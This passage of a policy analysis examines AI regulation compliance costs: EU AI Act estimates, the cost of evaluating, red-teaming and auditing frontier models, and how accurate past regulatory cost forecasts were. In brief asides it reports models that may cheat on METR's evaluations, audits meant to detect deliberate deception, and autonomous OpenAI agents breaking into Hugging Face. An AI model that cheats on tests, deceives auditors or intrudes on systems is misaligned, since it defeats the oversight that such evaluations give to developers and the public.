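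The rest came from an assumption that sectors would catch up between 2021 and 2025, with the biggest increase in 2023, the year after the team expected the law to take effect. But firms that improve because they are getting used to a law would not have made those improvements without it. Their costs may well fall with practice, and an estimate should allow for that, but only the 9% is business-as-usual cost. Since the high-risk requirements will first apply in December 2027, firms have had no practice with them yet, and the first year is likely to cost more than the €18,629 per system that the team projected for 2025.

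The Commission seems to have counted part of the saving twice. The team's 36% deduction for business as usual was an average across all five requirements. The Commission treated all of the robustness and accuracy cost as business as usual, which alone removes 37% of the total, and then took another third off the remaining requirements. Without the second cut, its estimate per system would be around €11,000 instead of €6,000 to €7,000.

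Mueller made a more basic objection, telling Tech Monitor that the law is unnecessary if firms already ensure that their systems are robust. The Commission's spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights cannot depend on the goodwill of companies. Both points have some merit. A rule adds neither cost nor protection at a firm that already tests its CV screener for bias. The protection comes from making other firms test, which costs them money, so an official who counts that protection as a benefit of the law cannot leave out those firms' costs.

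### Who already has a quality management system?

The €6,000 to €7,000 estimate does not include the quality management system, which matters more to a small firm than the Commission's deduction. Renda and colleagues took their estimate of the system's cost from Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, who described a company of 100 people launching one medical device. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the team's workshop thought Cobbaert's numbers were the most realistic.

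| Cost for a firm of 100 people | No system yet | System in place |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff and document the system | €4,800 | €4,270 |
| Set up an information security system | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Outside audits of both systems | €65,100–97,650 | €65,100–97,650 |
| Product file and its outside review | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
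| Total one-off cost | €193,000–330,050 | €117,750–174,800 |
| Each year afterwards | €71,400 | €71,400 |

Mueller's "up to €400,000" is the top of the first column plus one year's running costs, a total of €401,450. Mueller calculated that this would take about 40% of the profits of a small business with a turnover of €10 million. As the Commission told Tech Monitor, the estimate was for a firm of 100 people, not 50 or fewer, and for the exceptional case of a firm starting from nothing. Correcting for firm size makes only a modest difference, because Renda and colleagues assumed that about half the cost of setting up and auditing the systems is the same for any firm. For 50 people, they estimated €216,000 to €319,000.

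The second correction matters more, but it does not remove the cost either. The study's one-off total for a firm that already has a quality system is still at least €117,750, mostly for outside audits and a security system. The yearly figure for such a firm, €71,400, is probably too high, because €62,400 of it is for oversight, which the team wrote was indistinguishable from business as usual.

Neither column fits the firm selling CV-screening software, because it may assess itself and so needs no outside audit. Excluding audits and the product file, a firm of 100 people would pay between €177,000 and €257,000 in the first year if it had no quality system, about €40,000 if it already had one, and less than €10,000 if it also had a security system. The cost for a self-assessing firm can therefore vary by a factor of 25 or more, depending on which systems it already has.

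The number of firms that have to build a quality system could also change the total for the whole EU. The Commission assumed in its 2025 calculation of the registration duty that 7,425 firms develop high-risk systems. If a tenth of them had to build a quality system at the middle of the range above, they would spend about €160 million in the first year. If half did, they would spend about €800 million, more than the Commission's whole estimate for 2025. Both sums are illustrations, since many of these firms have fewer than 100 staff and nobody had counted how many lacked a quality system. Commission staff nonetheless assumed that most already had one.

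Mueller told Tech Monitor that if the Commission believed firms would have no such costs, it should offer to reimburse them. Mueller also said that a requirement only established firms already meet would protect those firms from new competitors. The Commission's spokesperson pointed to its support measures for new firms. Renda and colleagues also expected the upfront cost to deter some small firms from entering the market, but thought critics should not overstate the effect.

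### The €31 billion in 2026

Five years later, the same total as Mueller's, €31 billion, appeared in a headline. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, published in March 2026, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), director general of the digital technology industry group DIGITALEUROPE, argued that the EU should remove extra costs and unnecessary rules for makers of machines and medical devices.

If the figure is that total, it covers AI spending in every part of the economy, including property and retail, not just the companies in the article. For manufacturing as a whole, Renda and colleagues estimated €1.7 billion in 2025 if every AI system were covered, which would be about €170 million if a tenth were. Makers of medical devices are also the firms most likely to have a quality management system already, but they need an outside assessor, so their cost per product may be above average.

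Mueller's total covers 2021 to 2025, but the requirements for AI in machines and medical devices will not apply until August 2028.

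## What does testing a frontier model cost, compared with documenting it?

The Commission's 2021 estimates do not cover general-purpose models. The Future Society, a non-profit, made an early attempt to estimate the cost of the AI Act's duties for these models in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published during the final negotiations on the Act. It estimated that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of what a developer invests in a model, and used the result to argue for stricter binding requirements.

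### An early estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the European Parliament's draft of the duties, because it was the strictest version under negotiation. The article would have required developers to test a model throughout its development with help from independent experts, write technical documentation and set up a quality management system. The estimate covers only extra work, so it leaves out the red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) that companies already did.

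For internal testing, The Future Society assumed five additional staff for three months. Two were researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest salary it found in a job advertisement, and three were legal and operations staff on €200,000. It assumed the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. For external testing, it assumed ten days of expert work at $3,000 a day, or 30 days over three months for the largest models. It added €30,000 for the evaluator's other costs and the time of the developer's staff who assist. It also assumed a 10% chance that the smallest models would fail and need a second evaluation, rising to 90% for the largest.

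| Training compute (operations) | Investment | Internal tests | External tests | Documents and quality system | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵) | €457 million | €508,000 | €161,000 | €360,000 | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
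| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

For the smallest models, technical documentation and the quality management system together cost €360,000, as much as internal testing. This is mainly because of a borrowed estimate of about €330,000 for the quality system, which matches the top of Renda and colleagues' range for a firm starting from nothing. The remaining €20,000 to €30,000, for documentation, is probably the same study's total for all five high-risk requirements, of which documentation itself was only €4,390. Without the quality system, testing makes up more than 90% of the cost for every size of model.

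The percentages are low partly because The Future Society divided by the full price of the hardware. For GPT-4, it counted the purchase of about 25,000 chips, although a developer can use the same chips to train later models. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of training a frontier language model at $50 million to $100 million. As a share of $100 million, the compliance cost for GPT-4 would be about 1.1% instead of 0.22%.

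Both the rules and the budgets have changed since 2023. The Act as adopted requires model evaluations only from providers whose models may pose "systemic risk", by default those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 1.34% therefore describes models whose providers now have mainly documentation duties. The most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts data from the research group Epoch AI. If total investment grew as fast and compliance cost the same, the share for the largest models would now be about 0.02%, but testing has also become more expensive.

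### What each kind of test costs

In an automated evaluation, a model attempts a set of tasks and software scores the results. The computing is fairly cheap. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that testing nine models on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost about $40,000, or about $4,400 per model. But a single run is a poor measure of reliability. On one benchmark, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% when they had to succeed on all eight runs. Running the leaderboard's tests eight times would raise the cost to about $36,000 per model. PaperBench, in which an AI agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 for one run and more than $75,000 for eight.

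Evaluators can save money by stopping a model early, but they may then miss some of what it can do. In one simulated cyberattack run by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), no model succeeded with a budget of less than 30 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. In other UK AISI experiments, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the institute raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

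The price of such a run is easy to get wrong. Crosley, in *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, discusses an estimate of $12,500 for one attempt of 100 million tokens with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. That figure is an upper bound because it applies the model's output rate, which is five times its input rate, to every token. The institute later reported paying roughly $85 for a run of the same length with cheaper models.

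The staff who build and check the tests usually cost more than the computing. METR, an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do, runs about 1,000 attempts for each model it evaluates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the attempts should take about a day, but the whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks because the infrastructure breaks and people have to review runs in which the model may have cheated. METR also pays human experts to do the same tasks for comparison. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein guessed that this had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and said that creating the tasks had cost more.

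These costs recur because more capable models need harder tests. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, so METR had to design longer ones, which take human experts longer and cost more to check. Cottier's *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (2025) suggested that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year.

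Prices for expert red-teaming are harder to find, but The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day gives a rough guide. At that rate, ten specialists in fields such as virology and computer security would cost $600,000 for four weeks.

Trials with human participants can show whether a model helps a beginner do something dangerous, which written tests cannot. In early 2025, AI systems began to outperform biology experts on written tests, but nobody knew how much they would help a novice at a laboratory bench. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which the research organisation Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and frontier models with their safety classifiers switched off. The participants worked on five tasks over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions.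 The models helped with some steps, but did not significantly increase the number of people who completed all three core tasks.

The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026). That is in line with the cost of written biology tests, two leading examples of which METR puts at $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Most of the cost is fixed, so an organiser can add another model at little extra cost, and several developers could share one trial. The industry's association and the non-profit Sentinel Bio are already jointly funding a large laboratory study, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

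The cost of an outside audit depends on how much the auditor examines. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system and reading a limited amount of internal information. The next level takes at least months and adds staff interviews, extensive internal documents and deeper access to the models. The third would take several years, and the fourth would be continuous and able to detect deliberate deception, but neither is feasible yet.

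We can estimate the staff cost from the budget of AVERI, the non-profit institute that Miles Brundage founded. Fortune (2026) reports that AVERI was trying to raise $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI is a think tank and does not sell audits, but auditors would need similar staff. At that rate, six people would cost about $700,000 for three months, and ten would cost about $4.6 million for a year.

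An audit can also be very cheap if it examines little. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the outside investigation that followed a break-in by autonomous OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers worked on it for six days, which would cost $54,000 at $3,000 per researcher per day. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report.

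The table adds these components up for one model. The amounts are illustrations based on the prices above.

| Component | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running automated evaluations | The leaderboard's nine benchmarks and PaperBench, eight runs each | $110,000 |
| Evaluation staff | Five people for three months, as The Future Society assumed | $390,000 |
| Expert red-teaming | Ten experts for 20 days | $600,000 |
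| Outside audit | Six people for three months | $700,000 |
| Human trial | One trial, paid for by one developer | $1,900,000 |
| Total | | $3,700,000 |

### What the documents cost

The main documents are a safety framework, a report on each model and reports on any serious incidents. The nearest official figure for such paperwork is the Commerce Department's 333 hours a year for each company. At $100.61 an hour, California's rate for lawyers, that is about $33,500. A much more generous assumption is that two legal or policy staff do nothing else for a year. At The Future Society's salary figure of €200,000 each, that would cost about $430,000.

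Testing costs $3.7 million in full, nearly nine times the high estimate for documentation and about 110 times the low one. Without the human trial, it still costs $1.8 million, about four times the high estimate for documentation.

These figures cover only the writing. A model report that describes tests is cheap only if the developer has already paid for those tests, and a safety framework may commit the developer to safeguards that cost far more than writing it did. Writing up an incident could take a day or two, while investigating it takes engineers away from other work for weeks.

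### The same bill for small and large developers

Most of these costs depend on what the evaluators do, not on what the developer spent on training, so the same bill is a much larger share of the cost of a cheap model.

| | $10 million model | $100 million model | $1 billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents ($0.43 million) | 4.3% | 0.43% | 0.04% |
| Tests without the human trial ($1.8 million) | 18% | 1.8% | 0.18% |
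| All tests ($3.7 million) | 37% | 3.7% | 0.37% |

The bill might force the developer of the $10 million model to give up the project, but it would hardly affect the developer of the $1 billion model. Many notable models are close to the cheap end. *What Open Technology Tells us about the Costs of AI* puts their average training cost between 2022 and 2025 at around $18 million, so the full bill would be about a fifth of that. The $18 million covers only the final training run, not the experiments developers pay for beforehand.

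This is a good argument for exempting small developers from expensive tests. If legislators wanted the full cost to stay below 1% of training cost, they would have to exempt models that cost less than $370 million to train. Without the human trial, the limit would be $180 million. A developer just above New York's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would spend 0.74% of its revenue on the full cost. If it released four models a year and repeated everything except the human trial, it would spend about $9 million, or 1.8%.

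Legislators could also require a cheap test of every developer, and expensive tests only where the cheap one finds a reason for concern. METR writes that until recently, companies could help rule out biological risks by showing that a model did worse than experts on written tests. A small developer whose model still does worse than experts might need only the automated evaluations and the staff to run them, which would cost about $500,000. That is still 5% of the cost of a $10 million model, so sharing tests and results would help.

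A fixed size threshold may exempt dangerous models as they get cheaper. Cottier estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. If training costs also fall quickly, a developer below the threshold could soon release a model that matches a frontier model from a year or two earlier. Legislators would then have to either lower the threshold, which would impose a higher relative cost on smaller firms, or let these models go untested.

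Small developers can have other disadvantages that percentages don't measure, such as being unable to budget for rules they haven't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House had previewed its unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models but had largely left out open-source developers.

The running cost also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's results. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calls evaluation a "rounding error" for companies that train frontier models, but notes that academic groups, journalists and government institutes may run out of money first. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, costs more than $150,000. If a law requires outside evaluation without specifying who pays, only a few organisations may be able to afford it.

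### Delay, scarce experts and secrets

For the largest developers, then, the money spent on testing is negligible. Their stronger objection is that spending figures leave out the burdens that matter most to them, of which delay is probably the largest. METR writes that companies typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model's training and releasing it. The lowest level of audit takes at least a few weeks. The trial with novices took eight weeks after long preparation, and developers released four new frontier models while Active Site's participants were at work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such trials can take months to plan and run.

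Unlike the cost of testing, the cost of delay rises with the size of the developer. Suppose a new model would raise revenue by a fifth. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a four-week delay would hold back about $7.7 million, twice the full testing bill. For one with $20 billion, it would hold back about $308 million, more than 80 times the bill. Some of this revenue would arrive later, and the developer would save the cost of serving customers in the meantime. But it could lose more than the revenue held back if customers moved permanently to a rival. A rule that made every competitor wait would reduce that risk.

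Testing delays a release only if the developer has to wait for the results. Evaluators can start on earlier versions of a model. METR also proposes running human trials about twice a year, separately from any release, to check whether the quicker tests are still reliable. A company that finds a problem after release can then tighten its safeguards. METR concedes that this doesn't work for releases that developers cannot reverse, such as models whose weights anyone can download, or where a few months of exposure would be intolerable. In those cases, adequate testing does delay the release.

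The shortage of experts is a more immediate constraint than money, at least for human trials. METR names talent as the main barrier to running more of them, especially people who can organise a large study. Auditing has the same problem. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, says that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Requiring audits of every frontier developer at once would probably drive up pay. If the cost of red-teamers and auditors tripled, the total for both would rise from $1.3 million to $3.9 million, which is still under 0.4% of the cost of a $1 billion model. The largest companies could afford that, but the new auditors might have to come from the companies' own safety teams.

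The cost of protecting company secrets is the hardest of these to estimate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. The companies worry that evaluators who work inside one company could take what they learn to a rival. One measure under discussion would bar evaluators from working at two companies at the same time, which would further limit an already small supply of evaluators.

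The fear of leaks is reasonable, since thieves have already stolen research secrets from at least two frontier companies, according to Brundage and colleagues. But companies also share sensitive information with financial auditors and hired hackers under strict terms. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, though Anthropic could still redact proprietary information. He probably would not have proposed this if the company thought the risk to its secrets was prohibitive.

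Developers can sometimes keep a model's internal workings private by paying for more testing. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied their access to a model's internals, the number of queries they could make and their computing power. More queries and computing mattered more than access to the internals when the task was to measure whether a model treated two groups differently. But access to the internals was decisive when the auditor had to detect whether a developer had passed off the model's response to a different input as its real answer. The experiments used small models, so the exact trade-offs may differ for frontier systems. If the pattern holds, auditors who have to consider deception will need the access that developers are most reluctant to give.

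## Do cost forecasts turn out too high?

Almost all the cost figures for AI rules so far are ex ante estimates, forecasts made before firms had to comply. For some older rules, researchers later produced ex post estimates, which measure what firms actually spent, so we can check how accurate the forecasts were. Most of this evidence concerns American rules on pollution and workplace safety.

The best-known case is a 1990 law that made American power plants cut their emissions of sulphur dioxide. Early industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. The law let plants trade permits to pollute, and a permit for one ton cost about $75 in 1997 and $150 in early 1999. The $1,500 estimate came from industry, which had a reason to exaggerate, so the gap is weak evidence that governments overestimate the cost of rules, though many people took it that way. Whether regulators' own forecasts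 are too high is a separate question that matters more for policy, because an agency that regularly overestimates costs will tend to choose weaker rules.

### A comparison of 25 rules

In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (1999), Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson of Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, looked for rules that had both a regulator's cost forecast and a fairly detailed later study of the actual costs. They consulted more than 50 experts, some of whom recommended rules whose costs nobody had measured in detail. They found 25 rules that qualified: ten from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), eight from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), four from California and three from other countries.

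The studies differed too much for an average error to be meaningful, so the researchers counted accurate and inaccurate forecasts instead. They called a forecast accurate if the measured cost fell within the forecast's own margin of error or within 25% of the forecast.

| What regulators forecast | About right | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
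| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington and colleagues wrote in their abstract and conclusion that forecasts of total cost were too low for six rules. That appears to be a mistake, because six is the count for cost per unit, and their rule-by-rule appendix lists only two for total cost. Those two were a ban on the pesticide aldicarb and a workplace rule on powered platforms. OSHA expected the platform rule to save money, but a downturn in construction kept the savings below the forecast. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) extended the comparison to 28 rules in a journal article of the same title. Forecasts of total cost were too high for 14 and too low for three.

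The comparison of the 25 rules covers only direct costs, mainly equipment and its operation. Regulators' forecasts rarely or never include disrupted production, managers' attention diverted to compliance, or investment that firms give up, and the later studies mostly omit them too. People who think regulators underestimate costs often have these omitted items in mind, so the comparison doesn't test their view.

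### Cost per plant and total cost

Suppose a regulator expects 100 plants to spend $200,000 each, or $20 million in total. If half of the plants ignore the rule and the others spend exactly what the regulator expected, the total is only $10 million. The forecast total was double the actual one, although the forecast for each plant that obeyed was correct. Harrington and colleagues note that society pays less in such cases but also gets less, and here the public gets only half of the protection.

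Among the 18 EPA and OSHA rules, the forecast of cost per unit was too high six times and too low six times, but the forecast of total cost was too high ten times and too low only twice. Much of the difference came from errors in predicting how much pollution or exposure the rules would remove.

A rule can cost less in total than forecast because firms did not comply as the regulator expected. Complying with OSHA's 1976 standard for coke ovens cost more per unit than OSHA had forecast, but the industry spent far less than expected because many firms did not fully comply. OSHA's rule on workplace lead also cost less in total than forecast, partly because firms gave workers protective gear instead of installing the cleaner equipment that OSHA had in mind. Lead levels in the plants' air were still above the limit in 1994, 16 years after the forecast. For four of the 12 rules with overestimated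 totals, Harrington and colleagues noted that compliance differed substantially from what the regulator had expected.

Accuracy also depended on the type of rule. Regulators overestimated the cost per unit for seven of the eight rules that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits or road tolls. For the other 17, they overestimated it five times, underestimated it six times and were about right six times. Harrington and colleagues worried that incentive schemes, which are rare in practice, were over-represented because economists like to study them. None of the AI laws uses permits or tolls, so the 17 conventional rules are the better guide, and regulators showed no tendency to over- or underestimate their cost per unit.

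### Why the forecasts missed

Regulators usually price equipment that already exists, partly because courts may ask them to show that firms can comply. Firms then find cheaper methods. When OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used in making PVC plastic, a new process that removed more of the gas came onto the market within a year, and the direct cost was 20% to 25% of the forecast. Scrubbers, the devices that clean power plants' exhaust, removed about 95% of the sulphur dioxide instead of the 80% to 85% that analysts had assumed. However, OSHA also expected new smelting methods to reduce lead exposure, and those had still not arrived in the mid-1990s.

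The baseline, meaning what would have happened without the rule, was another common source of error. Analysts of the sulphur dioxide law failed to foresee about two million tons of reductions that the law did not cause. Many of these came from railway deregulation, which allowed more low-sulphur coal to reach eastern power plants. For OSHA's asbestos rule, analysts overestimated workers' initial exposure. All the baseline errors in the sample made the forecasts too high, though in principle such errors can also make them too low.

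Some forecasts estimated the cost of a version of the rule that never took effect. Agencies often propose a strict rule and soften it after firms object, and Morgenstern and a colleague had earlier found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules they examined. Harrington and colleagues believed agencies often fail to update the forecast after such changes, especially those made days before publication, but their evidence was anecdotal.

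An agency may also deliberately forecast the most a rule could cost, because an underestimate could embarrass it or weaken the rule in court. Forecasts based on industry data can be too high even when firms report honestly. A firm estimating the cost of a draft rule may quote the price of standard equipment, since it has little reason to pay engineers to find a cheaper solution for a rule that may still change.

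Firms complain when a forecast is too low, but nobody has the same reason to object when it is too high, so officials correct more underestimates than overestimates. Harrington and colleagues compared this with public works, which are notorious for cost overruns. There, the agency and its contractor both want the project to go ahead, and neither gains from pointing out that the budget is too low.

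They rejected the idea that regulators understate costs to expand their own powers, at least for the EPA and OSHA, because they found no systematic underestimation in the data. But they considered 25 rules too few to rank the causes.

### A second look at the EPA

Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) used stricter criteria in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*. They included only peer-reviewed studies and found 28, covering 13 EPA rules. About half of the studies concern two programmes for power plants, which have to report unusually detailed data. Kopits and Wolverton worked at the EPA.

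The most consistent finding was that firms complied in ways the EPA had not predicted, which happened with ten of the 13 rules. When the agency limited toxic emissions from painting cars, it expected most plants to install equipment to capture the fumes. Carmakers mostly changed the paint recipe instead, often for all their plants at once. That was much cheaper, and some manufacturers and paint suppliers had begun working on the change before the rule.

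Only three of the 13 rules had enough evidence to compare total costs. The EPA probably overestimated the total for car painting. For a rule on pulp and paper mills, firms' capital spending was 55% below the forecast. The forecast total for the early years of the sulphur dioxide programme was about right, although people cite this programme more often than any other as proof of exaggeration. The EPA had forecast $700 million to $1.5 billion a year, and researchers put the actual cost at $700 million to $900 million. The forecast cost per ton was probably too high.

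The EPA probably overestimated the cost per unit for four rules, at least for some of the firms, and underestimated it for two, one of which required car emissions tests. In Arizona, repairs worked less well than expected, did not last as long, and saved drivers less fuel. Fraas and colleagues concluded that they could not say whether the EPA's forecasts are generally too high or too low.

The most common causes of error were an inaccurate baseline, which affected eight rules, and wrong assumptions about innovation, which affected six. Some forecasts expected too much innovation and others too little. The EPA's forecast for renewable fuels, for example, assumed large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. Producers never managed this at commercial scale, and fuel companies had to use more expensive alternatives.

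### Can forecasts be right on average and usually too high?

Forecasts are statistically biased if they are too high or too low on average. In *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011), R. David Simpson, then an economist at the EPA, reviewed ten surveys that compared forecasts with measured costs. Overestimates outnumbered underestimates in all ten, though not always by much. Simpson argued that the existing evidence suggests bias but does not establish it. The White House's Office of Management and Budget compared forecast and measured costs for 40 rules in 2005 and found 16 overestimates, 12 underestimates and 12 forecasts that were about right.

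Researchers often summarise such data by dividing each forecast by the measured cost and averaging the ratios. The average is usually above one, but Simpson showed that this would happen even if the forecasts were unbiased. Suppose a rule is equally likely to cost 50 or 150, and the regulator forecasts 100, which is right on average. The ratio is 100/50 = 2 if the cost is low and 100/150 = 0.67 if it is high, so the average ratio is 1.33. The forecast appears to be a third too high only because of how the ratio is calculated. A low measured cost can make the ratio very large, while a high one can only bring it closer to zero. Dividing the measured cost by the forecast instead gives 0.5 and 1.5, which average exactly one.

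Counting how many forecasts were too high can also mislead. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing 50 and a 20% chance of costing 300. The average cost is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 300 = 100, so a forecast of 100 is unbiased, yet it is too high 80% of the time. If a regulator issued five such rules and exactly one proved expensive, forecast and actual costs would both total 500, even though four of the five forecasts were twice the actual cost. A sample of five such rules has a 33% chance of including no expensive ones, and a researcher who studied that sample would conclude that the regulator always forecasts twice the actual cost.

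Real costs may well have this lopsided shape, because total cost is the cost per firm multiplied by the number of firms, and there is a small chance that both will be much higher than expected. In Simpson's example, the cost per unit and the number of units are each equally likely to take any value between zero and one, and about 60% of the resulting totals are below the average. Innovation could have a similar effect if firms usually find a cheap way to comply but occasionally face very high costs.

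A skew this mild doesn't explain Harrington and colleagues' results alone. Regulators got 14 totals wrong by the study's 25% threshold, and 12 of those (86%) were too high. Simpson's example would give about 61% under the same threshold. So either costs are more skewed than in that example, or the forecasts of total cost were biased. Harrington and colleagues' evidence on incomplete compliance supports the second explanation for at least some of the rules.

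Simpson also tested for bias directly. If forecasts are unbiased, a line fitted through the data, with the forecast on one axis and the measured cost on the other, should start at zero and have a slope of one. The test needs actual amounts for both, and only seven of the 28 rules in Harrington and colleagues' article had usable ones. Simpson added rules from the Netherlands and Britain to reach 18. The fitted line was:

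measured cost = −0.092 + 0.948 × forecast

The standard errors were 0.132 for the intercept and 0.084 for the slope, so the result is compatible with no bias, but also with measured costs that rise only about 80 cents for every extra dollar of forecast. In the published version, *Do regulators overestimate the costs of regulation?* (2015), Simpson warned that failing to find bias in limited and noisy data is not a strong argument that there is none.

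The individual errors were much larger than any average bias. One forecast was about a fifth of the measured cost, and another was more than 11 times the measured cost. Simpson concluded that the main problem with cost forecasts may be that they are inaccurate, whether or not they are biased.

The distinction matters to a regulator who is tempted to cut every forecast because most have been too high. In the example with costs of 50 and 300, a forecast of 50 would be exactly right four times out of five, but it would be only half the average cost. The regulator would be least prepared for the rule that cost firms the most.

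### When the error ran the other way

Pollution rules require firms to reduce something they can measure, whereas many AI duties require them to have procedures, document them and check that they work. The best-documented rule of this second kind is section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. It requires managers of listed companies to assess each year whether their controls over financial reporting are effective, and an independent auditor to check that assessment.

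In its final rule, published in the Federal Register (2003), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) forecast that the managers' part would cost $1.24 billion a year, or $91,000 per company. It used the usual method of multiplying hours by hourly rates. It allowed an average of 383 hours for each annual report, and usually assigned three quarters of the work to the company's own staff at $200 an hour and the rest to outside professionals at $300. The 383 hours is a three-year average based on the assumption that hours would fall by 75% after the first year, so the first year would take about 766 hours and each later year about 190.

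SEC staff (2009) later surveyed finance executives about their companies' spending in the year before and the year after a set of 2007 reforms. The table compares the forecast with their answers and with two surveys by FEI, an association of finance executives. Euromoney's *Survey finds SOx compliance costs exceed estimates* describes the FEI surveys.

| Source | What the figure covers | Cost per company |
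|---|---|---|
| SEC forecast, 2003 | Managers' assessment, average of three years | $91,000 |
| SEC survey, managers' assessment only | Average, before and after the reforms | $425,000, then $336,000 |
| | Median, before and after | $111,000, then $162,000 |
| SEC survey, with auditor's check | Average, before and after | $2.87 million, then $2.33 million |
| | Median, before and after | $1.19 million, then $1.04 million |
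| FEI surveys, companies with average revenue of $5 billion | First year, as expected in 2004 | $3.14 million |
| | First year, as reported | $4.36 million |

Critics of the SEC often unfairly compare its $91,000 forecast with the millions that large companies paid, which makes the forecast look too low by a factor of 30 or more. Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, a law professor at Northwestern University, pointed out in *About That $91,000* that the SEC prepared the figure to meet the Paperwork Reduction Act. It covers only the hours that managers' assessments take, and leaves out software, travel and the auditor's check. It also leaves out the cost of having effective controls, because a 1977 law already required them. Lee added that no critic seemed to have tried to estimate the same narrow quantity.

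The fairest comparison is probably with companies that only had to do the managers' assessment. Their average cost was around four times the forecast, and their median cost was 1.2 to 1.8 times the forecast. But these were mostly small companies, and the SEC had expected those with revenue below $100 million to need only about 100 hours, or roughly $22,500. The median cost was five to seven times that estimate. The survey answers may include some spending on controls that companies needed anyway, and executives who resented the rule may have been more willing to reply. Those problems could explain part of the gap, but they would have to be severe to explain all of it.

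The SEC left the auditor's check out of its forecast because, it reasoned, the Act itself imposed this duty and another body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, would write the standards for it. Companies still had to pay for the check. In the SEC's survey, they attributed an average of $821,000 of their audit fees to it in the year before the reforms. An official forecast can therefore follow the rules for such forecasts and still leave out one of the largest costs.

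The companies also underestimated their costs. Large firms in the FEI surveys paid 39% more in the first year than they had expected months earlier. Auditors' fees were 58% higher than expected, and spending on consultants, software and other vendors was 66% higher. This is unusual, because industry forecasts for pollution rules have mostly been too high. Simpson reviewed a study of 12 environmental and workplace rules in which 11 of the advance estimates, mainly from industry, were more than double the later cost.

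One likely reason for the surprise is that nobody knew how much work would be enough. The SEC did not prescribe particular controls, and expected this flexibility to keep costs as low as possible. Flexibility seems to have kept costs down in the sulphur dioxide programme, where power plants can measure their emissions, so managers know when a cheaper method is good enough. Companies have no comparable way to measure whether their controls are "effective", and an auditor who has to vouch for them has little reason to accept less evidence.

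Later costs support this explanation. In 2007 the SEC issued guidance for managers and approved a new standard for auditors. The average cost for companies with an auditor's check then fell by 19% in a year, and companies expected a further fall. Experience probably explains some of this, since costs also fell the longer a company had been complying. But it does not explain all of it, because companies in their second year of audited compliance after the reforms paid significantly less than companies in their second year before them. For companies complying for the first time, the difference was not statistically significant.

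Section 404 is a single case, so it doesn't prove that forecasts for rules on information and governance are usually too low. The Government Accountability Office reviewed paperwork estimates and found large errors in both directions.

### What carries over to AI rules

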